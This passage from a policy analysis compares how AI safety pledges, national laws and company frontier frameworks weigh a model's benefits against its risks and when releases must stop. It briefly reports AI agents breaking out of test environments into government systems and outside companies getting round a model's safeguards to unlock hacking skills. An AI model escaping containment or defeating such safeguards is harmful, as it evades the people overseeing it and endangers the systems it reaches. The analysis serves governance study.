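One clause does address how governments should weigh benefits and risks. Under it, countries should consider the importance of regulation that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks associated with AI". The wording is stronger on benefits, even though the document was written mainly out of concern for safety. To maximise something is to get as much of it as possible, but a government can take a risk into account and then accept it. Read literally, the clause resembles a net-benefit test that doesn't specify how heavily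 the risks should count. The difference in wording matters only so much, though, because a country that has only agreed to *consider the importance of* an approach can hardly break its word.

### How item 8 came to sit beside a promise to stop

The Seoul commitments were the first joint pledge in which companies promised to set thresholds. The 16 original signatories came from several continents and included Samsung, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Four more joined later.

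The text has three parts. In the first, the companies commit to developing and deploying their frontier models responsibly, in accordance with the commitments that follow, and to publishing safety frameworks. In the second, they affirm a list of current best practices "related to frontier AI safety". These are the eight White House items in the same order and nearly the same words, so the last is to develop and deploy frontier AI "to help address the world's greatest challenges". In the third, the companies agree to achieve three outcomes by following eight numbered paragraphs. These paragraphs contain the thresholds and the strictest commitment in any of these pledges, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot reduce its risks below the thresholds.

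This placement presents building and deploying frontier AI as a safety practice, like guarding a model against theft. The drafters seem to have copied the whole White House list, probably because removing an item would have meant reopening a text that many of the signatories had already accepted. If so, the presence of item 8 in the Seoul list is poor evidence that anyone there deliberately made promotion a part of safety.

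The placement also separates the promise to build from the rule for stopping. Suppose a company has a model that could speed up cancer research but cannot make it safe enough to meet its own threshold. It can keep both promises by holding that model back and using a safer one for the research. The promises conflict only if every frontier model the company could build would exceed a threshold. In that case the promise not to develop or deploy should prevail, because it covers this specific situation, while the promise to build is general. Lawyers commonly read contracts this way. The opening also supports this reading, since it makes all development and deployment subject to the commitments that follow. The text never states that safety takes priority, but it is difficult to read it as a whole and conclude otherwise.

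Item 8 could matter more when a company chooses its thresholds. Under the Seoul text, companies should seek advice from trusted outsiders, including home governments where appropriate, but each company decides for itself how much risk is intolerable. A company that feels bound to deploy frontier AI for the world's benefit could set a higher threshold from the start, and would then never need to break its promise to stop. The pledge contains no evidence that this happened, and any evidence would have to come from the companies' own frameworks.

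This freedom also limits how much the companies can reassure one another. Suppose two of them have models that each carry a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. One company holds its model back because its threshold is 0.1%, while the other releases because its threshold is 2%. Both have kept the Seoul promise, so the cautious company can't rely on the pledge to restrain its rival. A shared threshold would have solved this, but 16 companies from several countries would have found it much harder to agree on one.

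Two smaller changes made item 8 firmer in the Seoul version than in the White House text. The Seoul version has no explanatory paragraph, so it omits the softer promise to "support research and development" and the examples of climate and cancer. The signatories also defined frontier AI as highly capable *general-purpose* models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The LessWrong reply's suggestion that item 8 might be about narrow tools for medicine or weather was arguable for the White House text, but it doesn't fit the Seoul definition.

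The companies also reserved the right to change how they achieve the three outcomes, as long as they publicly explain why. That clause covers the paragraphs with the thresholds but not the list of practices, so the promise to stop is formally easier to revise than the promise to build. The difference probably matters little, because the companies call the practices "current", which implies that the practices may change too, and no signatory is likely to face complaints for deploying too little.

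In a separate declaration in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", without ranking them. The goals are surely related, but this description gives no guidance for when they conflict.

### Paris and New Delhi

The summits' names changed with their emphasis, from the AI *Safety* Summit at Bletchley to the AI *Action* Summit in Paris and then the AI *Impact* Summit in New Delhi.

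In the Paris statement, governments' main priorities include making AI innovation thrive and encouraging deployment that improves work and brings sustainable growth. Safety appears in a list of desirable qualities, after "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "ethical". This is a capability commitment by governments, since it promises to encourage the spread of AI, but it's hard to see what safeguard it could weaken, because the statement sets no threshold and doesn't promise to hold anything back. It is better described as a document promoting AI than as a safety document.

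Britain and the United States, the two most notable countries that refused to sign, had different complaints. Britain's government thought the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not address national security well enough. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Their refusals therefore don't show that the two governments shared a view of how the statement balanced opportunity and safety.

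Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China. It covers access to computing resources, skills, science, economic growth and trustworthy AI, mostly through voluntary cooperation. Its main aim is to keep poorer countries from missing out on AI, so much of its purpose is to spread the technology, and slow deployment in countries with few computers and AI engineers is one of the problems it is meant to address. The risk that these countries miss out is a serious reason to promote AI, but it supports giving people access to existing models more directly than building riskier ones.

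Developers made two separate commitments in New Delhi, to share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. Neither is a promise to build AI. The first could make it easier to weigh benefits honestly, because a company that counts benefits in favour of release needs some evidence of who gains and how much. Usage data would be a start but not enough, since it can show how many people ask a model about their health without showing how many the model helps.

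### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much shorter than the documents before it, with one page of text and another of signatures. Trump signed it, as did the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, sets out the contents in detail. The text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", begins with the aim of building "a positive future for the American people and the world", and makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Four layers of controls follow:

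1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that its models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
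4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to update their standards, and accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

None of this is a promise to develop, deploy or spread AI. The phrase about a positive future is only a benefit statement. Because the text covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, it assumes they will continue, but it doesn't commit them to doing so.

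The promotion of AI took place at the events around the signing. Trump praised the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He also backed building more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). That morning, Trump had launched an AI-powered website for federal services and vowed not to "stifle" the technology (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

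Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported the order and the accord as separate documents. The order may be good publicity for the industry, but renaming the technology doesn't oblige anyone to build it.

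The text of the 2023 pledge included a promise to build, but in the accompanying speech Joe Biden talked at length about dangers, including threats to democracy and disruption to jobs (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A reader who judged the two pledges by their ceremonies would probably be wrong about which one contains a capability commitment.

The accord's controls are in some ways stronger than those of 2023. It calls for an outside auditor to check whether a company's controls work and a board committee to oversee the results. The 2023 commitments called for testing by outside experts, but not for either of these. The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on when companies must stop. Its signatories must fix the problems they find, but they can apparently keep the model in use while they do so, and the text sets no threshold above which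 they must hold a model back. Five of the six companies had made the Seoul promise in 2024, and the accord does not withdraw it.

The Seoul commitments and the accord fit poorly with the claim that promises to build weaken pledges. The Seoul commitments contain both such a promise and the firmest duty to stop, while the accord contains neither. There are too few pledges, written by different people under different governments, to show that promises to build are harmless. But the accord shows that negotiators can leave out a duty to stop without replacing it with a promise to build.

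The accord sets no limit on speed, which is its main weakness under Gan's model of racing labs, and this omission is also hard to blame on a promise to build. The summit took place after technology leaders had suggested slowing frontier development to avoid risking a loss of control, according to webindia123. Amodei, the most prominent advocate of a slowdown among them, signed the accord but called it only "a start", as Basu reported, and told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber and colleagues. The companies had a second opportunity to promise restraint together, this time with no equivalent of item 8 to prevent it. The simplest explanation is that either the companies or the administration did not want a limit.

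Enforcement, too, came up mostly in conversation. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would join a committee to oversee the enterprise. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord itself creates no new regulatory requirements. Huang was the most optimistic about how the two aims fit together, saying "Trust and innovation are not in conflict." This may be true over several years, since a serious accident could drive away a company's customers. In the week before a launch, however, a company may have to choose between finishing a test and keeping its date, and the accord contains no rule for that choice.

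### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

The proposed compact includes beneficial use alongside oversight, much as item 8 appeared alongside the precautions of 2023. How it will treat beneficial use depends on the drafting. Governments might only express a hope that AI will do good. They might promise to deploy it in hospitals and schools, which would be a capability commitment they could largely fulfil with existing models. Or they might let expected benefits count in deciding whether a system needs human oversight at all, which would apply a net-benefit test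 to the oversight that Burnham wants to make unconditional.

His word "always" suggests that control should take priority in any conflict. The drafters could make this explicit with a single sentence, such as one saying that no expected benefit justifies deploying a system that people cannot reliably correct or shut down. Getting it accepted might be hard, because the G20 works by consensus and its members include both the United States and China.

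## National laws, strategies and safety institutes

A legislature can appoint someone to resolve conflicts between safety and deployment and give them the power to enforce their decisions, which the drafters of the pledges did not do. Most governments that regulate advanced AI also want more of it, so their laws and strategies usually aim for both safety and deployment. The opening clauses seldom rank these aims, so a reader has to look at the later provisions on who can stop which activities.

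### The EU and California

Article 1 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists several purposes in one sentence, including promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, supporting innovation, and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Lawyers could cite it to argue for either wider use of AI or tighter limits on it.

The later articles mostly put protection first. Article 5 bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, however useful they might be. Article 93 lets the European Commission require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The chapter on supporting innovation provides for "sandboxes", in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision, but even there Article 57 lets the regulator suspend a trial if nobody can adequately reduce a significant risk.

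Article 46 of the Act lets a national authority allow people to use a high-risk system before the usual checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. Benefits can therefore bring a release forward, but only certain benefits count, the authority makes the decision instead of the developer, and the permission is temporary.

The EU later made a larger concession to industry by deferring duties on high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses credit. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them when it took effect six days before that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the deferral the amendment's most significant change. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope,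 a leasing industry body.

Heuking (2026), a German law firm, describes the amendment as part of an EU simplification agenda and notes its aim of reducing the burden on businesses. The Commission also had a practical reason, since the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late. It first proposed tying the new dates to when the standards arrived, with a final deadline in case they never did. The European Parliament and member states chose fixed dates, so companies can wait until then even if the standards arrive early. A wish to relieve businesses explains this choice slightly better than the late standards do, although fixed dates are also easier to plan around.

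Growing worry about European competitiveness explains the timing of the delay better than the wording of Article 1 alone, which had contained both aims since 2024. The same amendment also tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, it bans systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The postponement covered high-risk uses and left in place the Act's separate duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

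California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, combines safety rules with a public computing programme. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents. A separate part of the law sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". CalCompute is a modest capability commitment by the state, since the group has to produce only a plan, and only if legislators provide the money. It does not weaken any of the law's safety duties.

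The earlier Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also included the CalCompute computing programme, but it would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Senate Bill 53 kept the programme but dropped the ban. New York's RAISE Act, which had no computing programme, lost a similar ban during negotiations with the state's governor. Opposition to the bans therefore seems a much more likely reason for their removal than the inclusion of a computing programme.

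Senate Bill 53 could still give legal force to a company's own pairing of safety and benefits, because it lets each developer set its own thresholds and then requires it to comply with its framework. The state can penalise a company for ignoring an absolute limit in its framework, but if the framework contains a net-benefit test, the state can only check whether the company applied the test as written.

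### Development and security in China

Article 3 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI services commits the state to giving equal weight to development and *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. Equal weight does not determine which prevails when the two conflict, but other articles do. Under Article 17, a company must carry out a security assessment if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. However, much of what regulators look for is forbidden political content, which has little to do with the dangers in most safety frameworks.

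The drafting of these rules is some of the better evidence that promotional language and looser duties appear together. China's internet regulator published a draft on its own in April 2023. It covered research as well as public services and required generated content to be accurate. The final version, published in July, added the phrase about equal weight, exempted research that never reaches the public, and asked providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Six more agencies had joined as authors by then, including the economic planning agency. Several of these agencies are responsible for growth and probably wanted both the phrase and the looser duties, so they might have agreed on the looser duties even without the phrase.

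China now pairs AI development with safety in legislation as well. Since January 2026, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has committed the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening its monitoring of AI's risks. On 3 November 2026, China's planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news outlet ifeng. The agency's main job is economic growth, so it may be a poor guardian of safety, but its involvement could also make officials elsewhere take the standards seriously. The important detail will be whether the new law specifies when a developer must hold a model back.

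### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley summit, and both removed "Safety" from the name in 2025. The institutes' work changed less than their names did, though many observers took the renaming as a retreat.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
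| Less emphasis on | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness |
| Tests that continued | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks |
| New or expanded tasks | Criminal misuse, with the interior ministry | Assessing foreign models, opposing burdensome foreign rules |
| Budget | No cut in the announcement | No cut in the announcement |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary before and after | Voluntary before and after |
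| Power to block a release | None before or after | None before or after |

The British government announced the change under a headline about tackling risks "to unleash growth", together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Politicians had been pressing for such a shift for some time. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee complained in 2024 that British policy had become too focused on a narrow view of safety and should do more for opportunity.

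Yet the institute's main weakness predated its name change. It had already failed to get access to some developers' models before release, according to a 2024 report by MPs that Rowe described in *MPs on AI*. After the change, it continued to test models and warn about safety. In 2026 it was among the outside groups that tried to defeat the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model's launch. On 29 November 2026 it warned the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, in a letter quoted by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

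The American change went a little deeper. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the renamed center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, and he asked it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The center therefore has something like a dual mandate, to test companies' products and to defend those companies abroad, although it has no power to police them. Its staff might hesitate to publish a finding that a foreign regulator could use. Still, developers continued to volunteer their models for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

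A more important change came a year later and involved no renaming. The June 2026 executive order gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, the power to decide which models count as having dangerous hacking abilities. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls this choice significant because a civilian standards body could have been given the role. The firm also points out that the criteria are classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them.

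### Safety for the sake of adoption

Many governments argue that deploying AI and making it safe don't conflict, because people will not adopt AI they don't trust. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes this case in detail and also calls for some of the strictest controls in any such document.

The committee reasons that Britain can get the full benefit of AI only by spreading it through the economy and society, and that this "will not happen if AI is not trusted". Recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems, have damaged trust, so the country must manage the risks better to gain the benefits. The committee lists ten gaps in British policy. Among them, the government has no statutory right to examine models and no power to restrict or halt deployment, and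 companies do not have to report incidents or provide evidence of safety before release. The AI Security Institute cannot fill these gaps because it "is not a regulator" and depends on companies' cooperation.

Using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the committee calculates that AI could add up to £38 billion to economic output each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The low estimates are less than a third of these figures. The first of the ten gaps is the lack of defined risk thresholds, so there is no official limit on risk to compare with these benefits.

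At the top estimate, delaying all AI adoption by three months would leave annual output about £9.5 billion lower than it would otherwise be. Halting one model would cost much less, because hospitals and businesses could keep adopting others. A minister who weighed the danger of one model against the benefits of all AI would therefore allow almost any model.

The argument from trust works well for visible, everyday failures. A business that finds an AI system leaking its customers' data will stop using it, and so will others that hear about it. A rule that prevents such leaks helps both safety and adoption.

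It works less well for rare disasters and for dangers nobody has noticed. Suppose testers find that a popular model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the public doesn't know and trust is high. Halting the model and explaining why would probably reduce adoption, at least for a while, and leaving it on sale would protect adoption until a disaster happened. The halt may still be better for adoption over decades, but that depends on a long-term forecast, and a minister who wants growth before the next election has reason to prefer a different forecast.

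The committee's own discussion of Chinese models shows that adoption can also outpace safety. The committee expects downloadable models to spread faster because they are cheap and easy to obtain, even though they are difficult to control once released. Many customers will evidently accept risks that worry MPs. For these models, a safe choice such as delaying an irreversible release could well reduce adoption.

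The power to stop models therefore needs a separate justification, which the committee partly provides. It wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, and insists that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. Neither proposal depends on trust increasing sales. The trust argument may still be politically useful, since it can win over people who care mainly about growth. But it would be risky to write it into the test for using the power, because a regulator told to stop models in order to maximise adoption would have to leave a dangerous model alone if it was popular.

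Burnham took up much of this in his principles for the Manchester Compact, which he set out under questioning from Liam Byrne, the committee's chair. Any British law that followed would need to settle which takes priority when control and benefit conflict, and his government has some reason to avoid the question. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes British policy to date as focused on the benefits for growth, with some important steps on national security.

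### A voluntary order and a forced withdrawal

The American government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 is mainly a strategy for promoting AI. It describes a race for "global dominance" and sets out policies to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and strengthen the country's position abroad. It also recommends that the government test frontier models for threats to national security, but sets no condition for holding a model back.

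The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave more attention to safety. Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Under the order he signed, developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models", which the NSA's director designates, up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

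This designation is a threshold, but a developer whose model crosses it is only invited to share the model. The developer can decline, or can accept and release the model whatever the government finds. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the administration's "one goal" as rapid deployment of the "best and safest tech". This goal doesn't settle what to do when the best model is not the safest, so on paper deployment takes priority.

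Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company disabled both models for everyone to make sure it complied. Fable had been on general release for three days.

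The government and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous Fable was. It had safeguards to block most of the hacking skills that Mythos offered to approved users. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a way round them that opened up the full skills of the stronger model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. This marginal-risk argument would be a good one if that demonstration were the only evidence, but the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not tell whether it was.

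Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos again. A Commerce Department spokesman said officials had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick then withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Both models were available again by 1 July.

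A government that wanted rapid deployment and had just disclaimed licensing had therefore forced a company to withdraw its best products, which no government had done under the EU's much stricter law. This is evidence against the simple view that promotional language stops officials from acting on a danger. It is weaker evidence that they put safety first, because the controls were aimed at foreigners, and a government that wants to lead the world in AI has its own reasons to keep a powerful hacking tool from other countries. The Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration was also already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. The think tank is a critic of Trump but accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

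The withdrawal did not strictly contradict the order. Section 3(c) states only that nothing in that section creates a power to license. It does not rule out officials using other powers. Just Security, a legal publication, had noted that the administration could not lawfully require permits without an existing or new statute, and export controls already had one. Predicting the government's conduct therefore required looking beyond the order to every other law that could take a model off the market, and then guessing whether officials would use it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the industry could not reasonably have expected them to.

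The withdrawal also made it harder for other companies to refuse "voluntary" requests. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the general launch had to wait until the administration approved it in July. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Critics with very different politics, including Cato and the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026), concluded that the voluntary scheme had become a licensing system in practice.

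The government also followed little formal process. According to S&P Global (2026), no other agencies formally reviewed the June controls, and the official in charge told Congress that no such review was required. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Despite its objections, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts". Congress would have to create that process and decide whether officials using it should consider a model's benefits.

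## Company frameworks: where benefits enter the decision

Until legislators decide whether a model's benefits should count in the decision to release it, each company decides for itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's main AI laboratory) all mention AI's benefits near the start of their frameworks, but they differ on whether those benefits can affect a release decision.

Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4, in force since July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 and dates from April. OpenAI's dates from April 2025, but OpenAI used it to classify Astra in September 2026, two weeks after promising to revise it.

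| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are benefits in the preamble? | Yes, as an aim that benefits exceed costs | Yes, as support for Google's innovation and deployment | Yes, for AI in general and for each dangerous capability |
| In the definition of thresholds? | No | No | No |
| In the choice of safeguards? | Not explicitly | Yes, as costs to innovation | Slightly, through a preference for "non-disruptive" measures |
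| In the release decision? | Yes, for the models in each Risk Report | Only for publishing a model's weights (its downloadable files) | Not explicitly |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, sometimes with the board and a trust | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the board can overrule |
| Is there a method for estimating benefits? | No | No | No |
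| Does the company promise to publish its reasoning? | Yes, with redactions | No, though it aims to share some information with governments | Yes for major releases, with redactions, but benefits need not appear |

Suppose a new model could speed up cancer research, but its safeguards leave a small risk that someone could use it to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would judge whether that risk was small enough, but it would not have to consider the benefit to cancer research. Google DeepMind would consider the benefit only if it wanted to let anyone download the model. Anthropic would have to explain whether the benefit justified the risk. Anthropic therefore gives benefits the most open role of the three companies, and OpenAI the least open.

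None of the companies mentions benefits when it defines a threshold. OpenAI tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind sets its critical levels at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Readers can't tell from the text whether anyone considered benefits when choosing those levels. If benefits affect when these companies stop, the effect is more visible later, when people judge the safeguards or decide whether to release a model.

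### Anthropic's rule, step by step

Anthropic aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". It makes this judgement in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The procedure for a model that crosses it is roughly as follows.

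1. Staff compare the company's safeguards with a standard that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should have a strong argument that its model won't make attackers significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe. The model would probably need protection against well-resourced thieves. Anthropic's plan for itself is more modest. It will extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.
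2. Staff estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, for each danger and overall. They must acknowledge a significant risk even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models.
3. Anthropic explains "whether, and if so why" it believes that the benefits justify the risks.
4. Extra requirements apply if the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic defends going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to it. The company must then compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected its conclusion. It must also describe any benefits of keeping its current models or building stronger ones, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.
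5. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and make the final decision on development and deployment. If marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.
6. Anthropic publishes the report and discloses where it has removed material. At least 200 employees receive the full version.

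Benefits matter most when Anthropic falls short of the standard it recommends to others. A model that met the standard should pose little risk, so even a modest benefit could justify it. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard for known chemical and biological weapons and for sabotage by misaligned AI. It does not state the same expectation for new weapons or for AI that can automate AI research, for which it recommends stricter safeguards. A judgement about benefits is therefore most likely to decide the outcome for some of the most dangerous models.

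The word "whether" allows Anthropic to conclude that the benefits do not justify the risks, but the policy doesn't specify what would happen next. The company would presumably restrict or withdraw the model. It promises to "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety, but does not promise to pause. Apart from some clauses about competitors that require delay, the policy sets no level of risk that Anthropic would refuse to accept regardless of the benefits.

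Anthropic can also release a model long before it publishes any judgement that the benefits justify the risks. A Risk Report covers models that are already public on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model the day after that date, the next report might not appear for about seven months. When a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks, but that analysis need not cover benefits. By the time the company publishes its judgement, many customers may depend on the model, and staff will find it harder to write that the release was a mistake.

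Anthropic's approval rules treat two justifications for releasing a dangerous model differently. If the company argues that its marginal risk is small because rivals would create most of the danger anyway, the board and the trust may have to give their approval. If it argues that the model will do enough good to justify the danger, the chief executive and the scaling officer can approve the report themselves and tell the board and the trust afterwards. The extra check on the marginal risk argument makes sense, because rivals who all use it can drive one another toward danger. But an inflated estimate of benefits can also lead to a bad release, and the people making the estimate may have the strongest reasons to inflate it.

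Outside reviewers might not correct this. Anthropic must get a full outside review when a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits information important for judging the risk. The trust can request one at other times. Reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous capabilities, and they comment on the company's reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions. They could criticise a claim about benefits as part of the reasoning, but they aren't required to know how to estimate the number of lives a medical tool would save. A yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

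### Google DeepMind and the cost of security

Google DeepMind weighs benefits mainly in advance, when it recommends how well companies should guard a model against theft. It uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level slightly above 2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. It argues that automated defences and society's ability to adapt would limit the damage from a theft, so higher security would probably not be worth the "costs to innovation". It recommends the same level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, partly because the harm would develop more slowly. It recommends level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research and level 4 for one that can fully automate it. It accepts that the cost to innovation may be substantial at level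 4, but considers a theft potentially catastrophic. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt this level.

These tradeoffs are real, and Google DeepMind explains them before it has a particular model to sell. A security expert could dispute its claim that defenders would adapt quickly enough after a theft, but couldn't work out how much innovation the company would give up to prevent one, because the reasoning contains no figures. Giving up innovation could mean slower medical research, or merely slower product launches.

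Benefits play a larger role in a second provision. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind normally has to reduce the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level before releasing it, and must also secure the model's weights. It can waive the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks. Some exception of this kind is unavoidable if weights are to be published, because weights that anyone may download can't be secured.

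The first condition still applies to such a release, and should be much harder to meet because Google DeepMind acknowledges that publishing weights may let people remove the safeguards. But it also allows staff to consider what other public models can do. If similar models with weak safeguards are already available, staff could judge that publishing another adds little risk and brings large benefits. Together, a marginal-risk test and a net-benefit test could permit an irreversible release that Google DeepMind would otherwise have refused. How often this could happen depends on how close freely downloadable models are to the company's best models.

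### What OpenAI requires, permits and encourages

OpenAI introduces each danger alongside a related benefit. Biological skills can lead to cures, and hacking skills can protect vulnerable systems. But when the Safety Advisory Group assesses a release, it considers how capable the model is, what severe harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk comes from other companies' models, but not the model's benefits.

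OpenAI could still weigh benefits when it judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It helps to separate what OpenAI requires of itself from what it permits and what it only encourages.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the High threshold and a halt at the Critical threshold. For major releases, OpenAI must also publish its reasoning, but may summarise or redact it.

OpenAI's leaders have wide discretion. They can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, make a decision without it, or accept "any residual risks". The board's safety committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them where necessary. Outside experts test a model's capabilities only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

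OpenAI encourages the group to recommend measures that are as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk of severe harm. If two safeguards work equally well, it makes sense to choose the one that delays a launch by a day over the one that delays it by a month. The choice is harder when the slower safeguard works slightly better, because the group then has to decide how much extra safety would justify the longer delay, and OpenAI gives it no rule for deciding.

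OpenAI's Preparedness Framework neither requires nor forbids its leaders to count benefits when they accept a remaining risk. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 text for clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complains that it generally doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must give. The post concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism fits the release decision well, though it is a little harsh on the framework as a whole, because the duty to halt at the Critical threshold is fairly specific.

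Sorting provisions by how strongly they are worded can show who has discretion, but not how they will use it. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards during training and concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. The discretion that let the company be stricter than its text could also let the same people be more lenient at other times.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

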